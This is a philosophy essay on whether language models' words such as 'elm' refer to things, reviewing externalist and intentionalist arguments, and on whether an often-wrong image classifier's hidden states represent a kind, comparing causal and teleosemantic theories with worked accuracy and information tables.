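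A test of Ruth's case would be easy to design. Researchers could show people her remark that elms keep their leaves all winter and ask them to write a reply. If most people replied that elms lose their leaves, they would be treating her word as meaning elm. If most replied that she must be talking about some other tree, that would support the description theory, although the researchers would have to check that people didn't just mean she had mistaken another tree for an elm.

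Cohnitz and Haukioja point out in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts* that it is far from clear what sort of variation in people's answers would count against externalism. Two gardeners may disagree about whether a sapling is an elm because one of them has examined it badly. They would still agree that its ancestry settles the matter, and so would mean the same by "elm". Their disagreement would be stronger evidence of a difference in meaning if they agreed about everything else to do with the tree, including its ancestry.

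## Do a language model's words refer if the model cannot pick out the things?

Ruth cannot recognise an elm, but she has seen trees, touched bark and swept up leaves. A language model trained only on text has done none of these things. Engineers train such a model on vast amounts of writing until it is good at predicting which word, or piece of a word, comes next. They then train it to answer questions, which makes it a chatbot such as ChatGPT. A model might output the sentence "Elms keep their leaves all winter." This looks the same as Ruth's remark, but it may be either a false claim about elms or only a string of letters that a reader can interpret as one.

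Most philosophers who discuss such cases ask whether "elm" in the model's output stands for elms, not whether the model itself is talking about elms. The answers can differ, as when the typist copied "elm" from a botanist's manuscript without knowing what it meant. The word stood for elms, but the typist was not talking about them. Unlike the typist's sentence, however, many of a model's sentences are new.

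### The argument from text-only training

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, set out a sceptical argument in order to reject it. A model trained on text has never tasted an apple and cannot sort apples from oranges. The argument can be put in four steps:

1. The model's only input is text.
2. The arrangement of words in a text does not determine what the words stand for.
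3. So nothing connects the model's word "apple" with apples.
4. So the model's word "apple" refers to nothing.

The best-known argument of this type comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who in 2020 imagined a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. As Koch reports, they held that the octopus could learn to imitate how people use "coconut" perfectly and still not know what the word means, because it cannot connect sentences about coconuts with anything in the world.

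Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this is a claim about what a system can learn from text, and that Bender and Koller did not directly consider whether the system could produce meaningful language. Like the typist, the octopus might produce a word that means coconut without knowing what "coconut" means. Someone can therefore agree with Bender and Koller about the octopus and still reject the fourth step.

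### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen answer the sceptic with two cases, one adapted from Putnam. In the first, ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have not said anything, true or false. In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. What he wrote is false, since it was Gödel who proved this, but he had to refer to Peano to write something false about him.

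Luke's knowledge does not explain the difference, because he has almost none. He first heard of Peano in an article consisting of a single false sentence, which credited Peano with the proof. His only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead, and he could not tell the two men apart. Even his belief that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano" could be false. If both men had gone by the name "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and acquired their present names later, Luke's word would still refer to Peano. It would do so because its history leads back to Peano, and the ants' trail has no such history.

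Suppose engineers train a model on the article Luke read, and the model outputs the same false sentence. Its word "Peano" also has a history that leads back to Peano. The sceptic is right that the arrangement of words does not determine what they stand for. But the third step does not follow, because the texts a model is trained on have histories as well as arrangements, and a word's history can connect it with a thing even if nobody who uses the word knows that history.

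Mandelkern and Linzen add the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and turns his brainwaves into messages. If Izzy learned to use the screen fluently and wrote that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, most people would presumably take him to be referring to Peano. The case is good evidence that sensory isolation does not prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a human being who has wishes of his own and expresses them in messages such as "Get me out of here!"

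### Whether a model belongs to the speech community

A word's history is not enough by itself to make it refer. Luke's use of "Peano" inherits its reference because he belongs to a community that uses the name for Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to know whether language models belong to that community too. They think models' fluency in conversation is some evidence that models belong, but they allow that there may be good reasons to deny it.

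One possible condition for membership in a linguistic community is drawing the inferences that other speakers draw. Ruth cannot tell an elm from a beech, but she knows that elms are trees. The boy who read about a sloop and took it for a seabird would draw the wrong inferences about sloops. A model would do better than the boy and should have little trouble with this condition, since it learns the connections between words.

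Another possible condition for reference is that the speaker intends to use words as their community does. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a demanding version, which requires speakers to have thoughts about reference and speech communities, because it would exclude children. They take a weaker version more seriously, which requires only that the intention be implicit. Luke meets this weaker condition and the ants do not, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model does.

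### Training in place of intention

Koch tries to answer that question without crediting models with intentions. For the sake of argument he assumes that they have no mental states at all. He argues that a model's training can do what an intention does for people who learn a word, which is to connect their use of it with earlier use:

1. The names in the training texts refer to things, because people wrote the texts.
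2. A learner inherits a name's reference if something ensures that the learner will go on using it as those texts do.
3. In people, an intention ensures this. Kripke required one to exclude deliberate changes, such as giving the name "Napoleon" to an aardvark.
4. Engineers build a model to use words as its training texts use them, and it cannot decide to do anything else.
5. So the names in the model's output refer to what they refer to in the texts.

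The philosopher Fintan Mallory had objected that intentional repetition does not link a chatbot's words to its training texts. Koch can agree, because he thinks that intentional repetition is only one way of securing the link. He also grants that chatbots continue human usage only because of how engineers happen to build them. Engineers could, for example, train a model to use "elm" wherever people use "beech", and its word "elm" would then no longer be linked to elms.

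Koch thinks the argument can be adapted to Evans's theory, on which a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it. Evans took this information to be beliefs, and Koch proposes that in a model it is statistical data about which words occur near the name. On this proposal, the source of the data is whatever the people who wrote the training texts got their information from, even if much of what they wrote is false.

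This version has trouble with names that many people share. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score. If most of the training texts that contain the name are about a famous boxer, the boxer is the dominant source, so on this version the message is about him and not the customer. Anyone who applies Evans's theory to models therefore has to let both the conversation and the training texts help determine what a name refers to. The problem is less serious for "elm", which rarely stands for anything but elms and their wood.

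### From names to kind terms

The argument so far concerns names, but "elm" is a general word. According to Koch, the difference does not matter here, because people pass on both sorts of word in the same way. A model usually acquires its words from people who already use them, so it does not need to have seen the samples that first fixed their reference.

Koch extends this conclusion to what the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms. A paradigm term applies to whatever stands in a certain relation to particular objects, given how those objects actually are. "Water", for example, applies to whatever is the same liquid as certain actual samples. Whether a word is a paradigm term depends more on how people introduced it than on the nature of what it names. Social terms such as "money" and "point guard" can therefore be paradigm terms along with "elm" and "gold", and the argument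 does not require kinds to have hidden essences.

The restriction to paradigm terms may be unnecessary. If training passes on whatever reference a word already has, it should do so for "bachelor" too. Devitt doubted that people could borrow such words without knowing the descriptions that go with them, but a model trained on English text can easily connect "bachelor" with "unmarried man". The argument is harder to extend to words such as "every" and "not", which do not seem to stand for things.

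### Whether grammar is enough

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, wants an account that covers those words too. He also doubts Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts do. A model turns pieces of words into long lists of numbers based on how often the pieces occur together, and people do not seem to learn language that way. Models also cannot do everything that people do with words. For example, a model without perception cannot see a beach ball and call it red.

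In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch answers that he was describing what engineers build models to do, not how the models do it. He adds that the causal theory never required speakers to perceive what they refer to, and that someone unable to apologise or give warnings could still use names. These answers are convincing. Ruth also uses "elm" differently from a forester in many ways, but her word still means elm.

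Green's own account relies on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is roughly uttering words as words of a certain language, in keeping with its grammar. A person can do this without understanding the words. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only that it is a Swahili sentence with a noun and a verb, and his words would still mean that the dog barks. By contrast, dust that settled into the same letters would not form words. Green argues that language models are sensitive enough to grammar to perform phatic acts, so their words have their usual meanings. He also accuses sceptics of inferring, from the fact that a model means nothing by its words, that the words mean nothing, an inference to which the typist's copy of the manuscript is a counterexample.

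Koch has two objections to this account. He argues that uttering words *as* words of a language requires an intention. If an English speaker coughs and the noise happens to sound like "go", the speaker has not uttered the English word. He also argues that grammar is too general to connect a name with its bearer. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and somebody he has never heard of happens to be called that, he is not referring to that person, even if his grammar is faultless.

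The made-up name shows that competence with grammar is not enough for reference. The cough is a weaker example for Koch, because his own argument replaces intention with training, and Green could likewise replace it with design by saying that a model's design makes its output English. But the relevant part of the design is that engineers trained the model on English texts, so Green would be relying on the history of the words, much as Koch does.

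### The designers' intentions

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees that the names in ChatGPT's answers can refer, but denies that training continues a chain of speakers. He argues that training uses texts only as data about which words tend to follow which. Someone can likewise count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Immanuel Kant or A. J. Ayer meant.

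Wheeler thinks that ChatGPT's words have meanings because its designers meant it to give true answers to people's questions and succeeded. He compares it to a bank's automatic emails. He and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and each gets messages from the same bank addressed to "Samuel". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind when a message goes out, but each message is about one of them because the bank and its customers set up a system to do that. A thermostat can likewise display a true statement of the temperature without intending anything, because its makers designed it to. On his view, an exact duplicate of ChatGPT that came together by accident would produce no truths.

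Wheeler supports his account of training partly with ChatGPT's answers to questions about how it works. These answers are weak evidence, since the program has no special access to its own workings and repeats what people have published about them. Engineers do train models to predict text, but it does not follow that training breaks the chain. Wheeler argues that what the writers of the text meant plays no part in the training, which would have gone the same way if the same words had meant something else. The same is true of people. If "Peano" had been the name of some other logician, Luke could have read the same sentence and learned to write the same message. Putnam's Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth learned "water" in the same way, though from people who used it for different liquids.

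The designers' intentions may themselves depend on the chain. The bank's system works because its records connect each message with a customer who once filled in a form. ChatGPT's designers have probably never thought about most of the words it produces. At most they intend all its words to have their English meanings, and what "elm" means in English depends on how people have used it.

### The missing intention

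Hattiangadi and Schoubye think all these accounts leave out the speaker's intentions, which they consider essential. They accept that a speaker may know nothing about what determines a word's reference, but they hold that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have these. If they are right, a model's outputs are as meaningless as the ants' trail.

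They begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they assume that she means the equipment. Most people would still judge that what Sita said was false, because she meant the animal. Her intention settles the meaning of her word even though her listeners have good reason to interpret it differently. If a model produced the sentence, there would be no intention to settle what "bat" meant.

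Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue more generally that the same letters could belong to countless possible languages and mean something different in each. Even among actual speakers, "boot" means only footwear to a Canadian but can also mean part of a car to a Briton. They conclude that a speaker's intention has to determine which conventions apply. The intention need not be conscious, and a child can have one.

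They give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit intentions of this kind:

- Before a model processes a text, a program breaks it into pieces called tokens, which often do not match whole words or meaningful parts of words, and replaces each with a number.
- The same type of model can process images, brain scans or the structure of proteins, and nothing in the numbers records that they stand for language.
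- Training only teaches the model to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has are about tokens, not about elms.
- There is some randomness in how a model selects its words, so it may give inconsistent answers to the same question.

These considerations are better evidence that models lack beliefs about elms than that their words do not refer to elms. If a chatbot outputs on Monday that elms are evergreen and on Tuesday that they are not, that suggests it has no settled opinion. But the two answers contradict each other only if "elm" means the same thing in both.

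Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whatever it means is also open to doubt. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on BERT, an earlier language model, which found that its internal codes for an ambiguous word fall into separate groups for the word's different senses when the surrounding words are taken into account. This does not show that BERT intended either sense, but it does show that something other than an intention can distinguish the senses. Where the context does not settle which sense is meant, Green says that the word is ambiguous. "Bat" would then be undecided between an animal and a piece of equipment, as Newton's "mass" was between two quantities, but it would still have more meaning than the ants' trail.

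The general argument is harder to answer, because Kripke thought that a speaker who learns a name must intend to use it as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue from his example of a man who names his aardvark "Napoleon" that without such an intention a word gets a new reference or none. But the man intends to give the name a new bearer, so the example shows that a contrary intention breaks the chain, but not that merely lacking an intention would.

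A parrot would be a better example for them. Suppose a forester's parrot has learned to squawk "elm". The sound has the right history, and the bird doesn't intend to use it in some other way, but few people would think it had said anything about elms. So history without a contrary intention is not enough. Koch could reply that the parrot does not go on using the word as the forester does. It only repeats the sound, whereas a model puts "elm" into new sentences that fit with thousands of others about trees, timber and disease. This is a real difference, but the sceptic can say it only makes the model a better imitator. The dispute is then whether an intention matters in itself or only for the continuity it normally provides.

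### What readers contribute

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why people seem to learn so much from text they consider meaningless. They say that readers supply the meaning. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and the output is that a bat is a mammal that can fly, the reader naturally takes "bat" to mean the animal. The reader in effect pretends that a competent speaker wrote the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning and allow that it can give people true beliefs and even knowledge.

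Awkwardly, this account implies that a reader who took "elm" in a chatbot's answer to mean holm oak would have chosen an unhelpful interpretation but would not have misunderstood the answer, because there was nothing in it to understand. Baggio and Murphy raise a similar worry in *On the referential capacity of language models*. If a model writes a biography of Peano, people want to be able to call its errors false. But if the name in the text refers to nobody, the text is true or false only as some reader interprets it, and readers may interpret it differently.

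People can apparently learn to refer with a word from something that does not itself use the word to refer, so the fact that they learn words from chatbots is weaker evidence against the sceptic than it seems. If Ruth first met the word "tamber" in a chatbot's answer and then asked a botanist whether tambers lose their leaves, she would surely be asking about the trees that the botanist calls tambers. But a child could pick up a word from the forester's parrot in the same way.

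### An internalist objection

Baggio and Murphy want to be able to evaluate what chatbots produce, but they reject the externalist account of how chatbots' words refer. They complain that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss names and natural kind terms as if they were typical words. It is hard to say what the history of "democracy" or "love" would lead back to in the world, and a model has no location for "here" to pick out. They also point out that the pieces of text a model processes need not have histories of their own. For example, one OpenAI program splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness".

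None of this affects "elm" very much. Baggio and Murphy allow at first that the externalist argument works for a narrow class of words that includes natural kind terms. How a machine divides up a word while processing it doesn't matter either. A telegraph breaks "elm" into dots and dashes, but the message is still about elms.

Their deeper objection is that people refer to things, and words by themselves never do. Words are instructions that human minds use in thinking and speaking. On this view, Luke's message and the ants' trail look exactly the same to a reader, and differ only because Luke had something to communicate and the reader supposes that he did. Since a model has no intention to communicate, neither it nor its words can refer.

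Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained on pictures of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. Even if it became as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia, they think its fluency would obviously have no philosophical significance. An externalist can agree, because the sentences in the ant trails have no history of use from which the model could inherit reference. The example is a problem only for people who think fluency alone gives words their reference.

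A more difficult challenge comes from a view they take from Cohnitz and Haukioja, that things outside a speaker's head can help determine what a word refers to only if the speaker's own mental states make those things count. For example, facts about Ruth make her word's reference depend on the word's history and not on her description of evergreen trees. If a model has no mental states, nothing about it can make outside things count in this way. An externalist could answer that the attitudes of the people who wrote the training texts are enough, just as the botanist's are enough for the typist. But the typist only copied the botanist's sentence, and the sceptic can deny that a sentence nobody has written before gets its meaning in the same way.

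### Chatbots and bare language models

Some philosophers think the answer depends on what a system does with its words. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for bare language models. One reason for the distinction is that a bare model only continues a text, whereas a chatbot may have tasks. If a chatbot orders an elm for a customer and the nursery sends a beech, the nursery has got the order wrong. Chatbots can also respond to correction, as Burge's patient did.

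A sceptic could object that a chatbot's response to correction is only more predicted text. The correction may also not last. Koch notes that most current systems do not add users' messages to their training data, so a chatbot that picks up a new name from a user will keep it only for that conversation. Still, the order from the nursery involves actual elms as well as sentences about them. This gives people a practical reason to treat "elm" in the chatbot's message as meaning elm, whether or not it is enough to make the chatbot a member of their community.

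Baggio and Murphy tentatively suggest that the characters a model plays in conversation, rather than the model itself, might count as members. People deal with these characters, and when they ask for a summary of research on electrons, they want "electron" in the summary to refer to electrons. But it is unclear how a character could supply intentions that the model lacks.

### New names for new things

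Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2024 that words can refer even if the model that produces them is not a member of any speech community. They compare models to photocopiers, which have no intentions but produce meaningful pages. A model does not copy whole texts, so its new sentences need some other connection to the meaning of its training texts. For Lederman and Mahowald, the connection is that the model's output depends on whether those texts were intelligible, meaning that someone could understand them in line with the conventions of a language.

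Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical patterns. A model trained on English*, an imaginary language with the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings, would turn out exactly the same as one trained on English. But the training texts would still be intelligible, since speakers of English* would understand them. Twin Earth showed that words can differ in reference when nothing inside the speakers differs, and an externalist can say the same of the two models.

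Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a harder problem, which is that models can introduce new names for new things. Suppose the botanist who found unfamiliar pollen in the lake asks a chatbot to name the kind of tree that shed it, and the chatbot produces the word "tamber" and several paragraphs about where tambers probably grew. Nobody has used the word before, so there is no reference to inherit, and the comparison with a photocopier fails. They point out that such cases would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. On one view of the mind, a system has these if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well.

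A simpler explanation of this example is that the botanist supplied the description and can adopt "tamber" as a label, just as she could if she had drawn the word from a hat. But a model might also describe and name a kind in a text that nobody has yet read. Koch allows that models could in principle introduce names by description, but his main argument does not explain how, because training can only continue an existing use of a word. The lack of intentions is therefore a greater obstacle to new names than to old words such as "elm".

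### Models that also take images

Much of this debate concerns models trained only on text, and Koch and Green both assume that language models cannot perceive anything. Many current models also take images. This changes some premises of the debate but not others:

| Premise | Does it hold for a model that takes images? |
|---|---|
| Text is the model's only connection with elms | No, if it has processed photographs of elms |
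| The model cannot tell an elm from a beech | Not necessarily; it depends on the model |
| The model cannot describe something in front of it | Not if a camera or a user supplies a picture |
| The model has no intention to use "elm" as other people do | Images alone do not settle this |
| The model does not belong to the speech community | Images alone do not settle this |

The argument from text-only training therefore does not apply to these models as it stands. But Mandelkern and Linzen's case does not depend on images, since they think Luke can refer to Peano without being able to recognise him. Images do not answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection either, because a system can sort photographs of trees without intending to communicate anything.

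A model that is given images can misapply a word to something it has been shown. Suppose a model labels almost every photograph of a beech "elm". If the word keeps the reference it has in the training texts, the labels are wrong, just as the man who always picks out beeches when he looks for elms is wrong.

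## Can a classifier that is often wrong still represent the kind?

A system's mistake in labeling a beech "elm" does not show that anything inside the system was about elms. An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs under a fixed list of labels. Most are neural networks, which pass the numbers that make up a photograph through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer produces a label. The numbers that the earlier layers produce are the network's hidden states.

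Suppose engineers train a network to tell elms from beeches, using thousands of photographs that botanists have labelled. In one of the later layers they find a pattern of numbers, S, that leads to the label "elm". Elms often produce S, but so do many beeches. S is an internal representation of elms only if it is about elms and the network uses it because of the information it carries. If S does represent elms, then when a beech produces S, the network misrepresents the beech as an elm.

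### What a hidden state cannot borrow

Ruth's word "elm" means elm even though she cannot recognise one. Kripke's and Putnam's speakers borrow the reference of their words from other people, so anyone who extends the argument to a classifier that cannot reliably recognise elms has to explain where its reference comes from.

The label "elm" has such a source, because botanists used an English word to label the photographs and engineers built the network to output the same word. It would have this source even if the network were useless. If we labeled elms and beeches by rolling a die with "elm" on three faces and "beech" on the other three, we would be wrong about half the time, but the words would still mean what they mean in English. We therefore can't infer anything about the content of S from the meaning of the label.

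S is not a borrowed word. It may be a list of several hundred numbers that nobody has ever used to talk about trees, and a second network trained on the same photographs may end up with quite different numbers. If the engineers call S "the elm state", the label is useful to them but does not change how the network works. Rhee (2026) makes a similar point about language models in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. A chain of speakers may explain why a model's word "elm" is connected with elms, but not what organisation inside the model allows that connection to guide its behaviour.

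A defender of the comparison could answer that Ruth's thoughts are not English words either. Some pattern of activity in her brain is about elms, partly because other people taught her the word, and S exists partly because botanists labelled photographs. This is a fair reply, but it replaces borrowing with a claim about how learning gives an inner state its content, and that claim needs a theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that such a theory must start from natural relations that do not already involve meaning, such as causes and histories of learning, because otherwise it would explain meaning by assuming it.

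### Why a mistake requires content

On the simplest causal theory, an inner state S means whatever causes it. If elms and beeches both cause S, then S means "elm or beech", so it isn't mistaken when a beech causes it. If a hornbeam also causes S, its meaning expands to include hornbeams, and there is still no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, as Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML*.

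They also point out that every link in the chain from a thing to an inner state helps cause that state. The tree, the light it reflects and the brightness of the pixels all help cause S, and the theory gives no reason to choose the tree as what S means. Saying that S means whatever causes it in good conditions does not help, because beeches may produce S even in perfect light. "Good conditions" also cannot mean conditions in which the network makes no mistakes, since the theory was supposed to explain what counts as a mistake.

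A state can be wrong only if it already has content, so it is misleading to ask whether a classifier's states have content despite often being wrong. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss an imaginary program called StopSignDetector. Small changes to an image, such as a few bits of coloured tape on the sign, can make real systems of this type fail, even when people hardly notice the change. Engineers call these failures misclassifications, but that is correct only if the program's output meant "stop sign". If it did not, the tape has only revealed which complicated property of images the program responds to.

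Cappelen and Dever also consider doing without content. People treat smoke as evidence of fire without asking what the smoke means, and a user could treat a classifier's output the same way. They doubt that this is any easier, because the user would still need a reason to expect the output to correlate with stop signs in new photographs. Treating the output as evidence may be enough for someone who only wants to know which trees to inspect first. But anyone who does without content can no longer say that the network misrepresented a beech.

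### What accuracy and information leave open

Suppose the engineers test the network on 500 new photographs of elms and 500 of beeches, with these results:

| | Labelled "elm" | Labelled "beech" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elms | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Beeches | 200 | 300 | 500 |

Classification accuracy is the share of photographs that receive the correct label, which here is 650 out of 1,000, or 65 per cent. Information measures something different, namely how much the label reduces uncertainty about the tree. Before anyone sees the label, the chance that a photograph shows an elm is 50 per cent. The label "elm" raises it to 350 out of 550, or 64 per cent, and the label "beech" lowers it to 150 out of 450, or 33 per cent. The standard measure compares how often each kind and label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

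I = Σ P(kind, label) × log₂ [P(kind, label) / (P(kind) × P(label))]

The sum has one term for each of the four cells in the middle of the table. For elms labelled "elm", the term is 0.35 × log₂(0.35 / 0.275), or about 0.122. The other three are −0.092 for beeches labelled "elm", −0.088 for elms labelled "beech" and 0.125 for beeches labelled "beech". The total is about 0.07 bits. A full answer to the question "elm or beech?" would carry 1 bit, so the label carries very little information.

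Accuracy and information can come apart completely:

| Test photographs and results | Accuracy | Information in the label |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of each tree, 90% of each correct | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 500 of each tree, 50% of each correct | 50% | 0 |
| 500 of each tree, 10% of each correct | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 50 elms and 950 beeches, all labelled "beech" | 95% | 0 |

When there are equally many elms and beeches and the network mislabels the same share of each, the formula reduces to 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a), where a is the accuracy as a fraction. Accuracies of 90 per cent and 10 per cent give the same value, because replacing one with the other only swaps the last two terms. A user who knew that a classifier was wrong nine times out of ten could reverse every label and be right nine times out of ten.

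If S led to the label "elm" in the classifier with 10 per cent accuracy, S might mean elm and be wrong nine times out of ten, or it might mean beech and be right nine times out of ten. The amount of information is the same either way, so we cannot use it to decide which description is correct. The label means elm, and is usually wrong, because "elm" is an English word. S is not an English word, so we cannot settle its meaning in the same way.

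In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image and then reaches to the left for things on the right. It is natural to say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are, even though it carries as much information about their positions as anyone else's. Baker and colleagues accept that scientists often call any state that carries information a representation, and that this is useful for many purposes. But this usage also makes causes and effects representations of each other, and it provides no basis for calling a state mistaken.

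A definition could supply what is missing. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) propose that a state represents whatever a chosen procedure recovers from it, and misrepresents if this differs from the true answer. For example, if the chosen procedure is a person's report, and the person sees a rope but reports a snake, the activity in their visual cortex misrepresents the rope as a snake. This allows for mistakes, but a researcher has to choose the procedure, and one that read S as "beech" would turn the worst classifier in the table into one of the best. The obvious choice is the network's own last layer, which turns S into "elm", but then S would get its content from an English word that people attached to it.

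### Whether training can fix the content

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave an early answer to the disjunction problem that suits machine learning well. He distinguished the period in which a creature learns to use an inner state from the time afterwards. The state's content is whatever it carries information about while a teacher's corrections are shaping it. If something else triggers the state later, the state is false.

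Training can serve as Dretske's learning period. Suppose the network labelled all its training photographs correctly, and beeches produced S only in the later test. On Dretske's view, S would mean elm and would misrepresent the 200 beeches labelled "elm".

Fodor objected that such a state may never have depended on elms alone. Those 200 beeches would presumably have produced S during training too, if the engineers had included them. Training on beeches as well as elms weakens this objection, because the network changes whenever it mislabels a beech in the training set. But the objection remains, since no training set includes every confusing beech.

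Dretske also held that a signal carries the information that a tree is an elm only if, in the circumstances, the signal guarantees that it is one. A state that coincides with elms 64 per cent of the time does not meet this standard. If the network confused the two trees throughout its training, S never met it either, and so did not come to mean elm. On this theory, then, only accuracy during training affects what S means.

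In later work, Dretske relied on function. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" is wrong because its function is to indicate how much fuel is in the tank. According to Landau and Keren, theories of this type hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Training would give the classifier's state S the function of indicating elms by linking S to the label "elm" because S indicated elms. A state can keep a function that it now performs badly. But Dretske still required that S once indicated elms, so a network that was never reliable in any conditions remains a problem for him.

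### Why beeches might trigger an elm detector

Fodor's own answer, which does not depend on the past, is that a state means elm if beeches produce it only because elms do, while elms could still produce it if beeches did not. Similarly, shops accept forged banknotes only because they accept real ones, but they could learn to refuse forgeries and still accept real notes. Fodor's condition does not limit how often beeches produce the state, so a state could meet it and be wrong most of the time.

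It is hard to say whether S meets Fodor's condition. Suppose S responds to oval leaves with straight, parallel veins, which both elms and beeches have. The engineers could stop beeches from producing S by making the network sensitive to the lopsided base of an elm leaf, and elms would still produce S. But they could also stop beeches from producing S by removing the response to oval leaves, and then elms would not produce it either. Only the first change gives the result Fodor needs, and he has to explain why that change is the relevant one.

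The theory may also give S the wrong content. Elms and beeches both produce S only because their leaves have a certain pattern, so S seems to depend more directly on the pattern than on elms. If S means "oval leaf with parallel veins", it is correct when a beech produces it, and the classifier makes its mistake only when the last layer outputs "elm".

### What training kept the state for

Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends on the function it was selected or trained to perform, and so on its history. In Ruth Millikan's version, content depends on how other parts of a system use the state, and what the world had to be like for that use to succeed. A beaver slaps its tail on the water and other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors survive when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. Coelho Mollo and Millière say the same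 of prey animals, which may often react to predators that are not there because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. They conclude that a system can have representations however inaccurate it is, provided it has the right function.

The classifier's later layers use S to produce the label "elm". When a training photograph showed an elm, this brought the network's output closer to the botanists' label, so training strengthened the connections involved. When a beech produced S, training weakened them. The successes with elms explain why the network has S, so S means elm, and the network makes a mistake when a beech still produces it. Millikan requires S to have succeeded often enough to explain why training kept it, but not to guarantee that an elm is present. This rules out a state that never helped the network label elms.

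Teleosemantics has its own version of the disjunction problem. A frog snaps at flies, but also at black dots moving on a screen, so it is unclear whether the state that makes it snap has the function of detecting flies or small dark moving things. Likewise, the function of S may be to detect elms, leaves with a certain pattern, or even park railings if every elm in the training photographs stood in a park. This resembles the qua problem, which arises when people name a kind by pointing at a sample. Training photographs of beeches in parks would help in the same way that foils help with the qua problem.

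Nicholas Shea's theory narrows the choice further. On his view, a state represents something only if it carries information that the system uses to perform a task, and the task can come from learning as well as from evolution. The state's content is the information that most directly explains the system's success. S's connection with a leaf pattern helps the network produce the right label only because the pattern goes with elms. Its connection with elms explains the success directly, so S represents elms. A state in an early layer may instead help later layers by carrying information about where the veins are, in which case it represents veins.

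On this theory, even a network that relied on park railings might represent elms, though it would be using a poor clue. People often recognise a pub in a similar way, by the sign outside. Shea requires a real correlation between S and elms during training, but it need not be strong, so a network that was never more than 65 per cent accurate could qualify.

### A mistake from whose point of view?

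Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent*, reject this whole approach. They describe a network that has learned to sort faces by age and classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old". In their view, the network has made no mistake from its own perspective, because it has detected wrinkles that are there. An ordinary classifier that labels a beech "elm" would likewise have correctly detected a pattern of leaves.

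Some critics of teleosemantics make two main complaints. The first is that a state's history cannot affect what the state does now, so content that depends on history cannot help explain behaviour. The second is that only an outside observer could know the history, and the observer's own representations would also need explaining. These critics propose instead that a system represents something only if it can detect its own mistakes. Someone who takes white grains for salt expects them to taste salty, and drops the idea if they do not. A robot could represent elms in this sense if it expected a tree with certain leaves to have rough bark, examined the bark, and withdrew its first judgement if the bark was smooth.

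The complaint about explanation is only partly right. The numbers in S are enough to explain why the network output "elm" on one occasion, but its history explains why S leads to that label at all. The complaint about observers is mistaken because S can have a history of helping to identify elms without anybody knowing it, just as a tree can have grown from a seed without anybody seeing it happen.

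The proposed test identifies an important ability that the simple classifier lacks, which is the ability to accept correction, as Ruth can from a forester. But requiring this ability for any representation seems too strict. A person who glimpses a rope, takes it for a snake and never finds out has still made a mistake. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya can answer that this person could have found out in principle, but then it is less clear why a network that engineers can retrain fails the test.

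### The same score with different histories

The dispute over history becomes sharper for states that have no history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact duplicate of a man. Landau and Keren explain that classical teleosemantics implies this Swampman's inner states have no content, because they weren't selected for any function. Shea agrees that the states have no content at first, but allows them to gain it once feedback from the duplicate's surroundings begins to shape them. A disk error that happened to produce an exact duplicate of the elm network would raise the same question.

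An ordinary copy is different, because it gets its numbers from the trained network. Cappelen and Dever ask whether a network trained on photographs of ducks in Oslo is still about ducks after someone emails it to Austin. Someone who holds a theory that relies on history can easily say that it is, because the training in Oslo explains why the copy has its states.

We can apply the theories to S in four networks. The first two made no errors in training. One then scored 65 per cent on new photographs, and the other scored 50 per cent on winter photographs of bare trees, with the same number of mistakes on each kind.

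| Theory | 65% on new photographs | 50% on winter photographs | Never better than chance, even in training | Accidental duplicate of a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S means whatever causes it | elm or beech | elm or beech | elm or beech | elm or beech |
| Dretske | elm | elm | not elm | no content |
| Fodor | elm, if beeches produce S only because elms do | the same | not elm | the same as the original |
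| Millikan | elm | elm | not elm | no content |
| Shea | elm | elm | not elm | no content until feedback shapes it |

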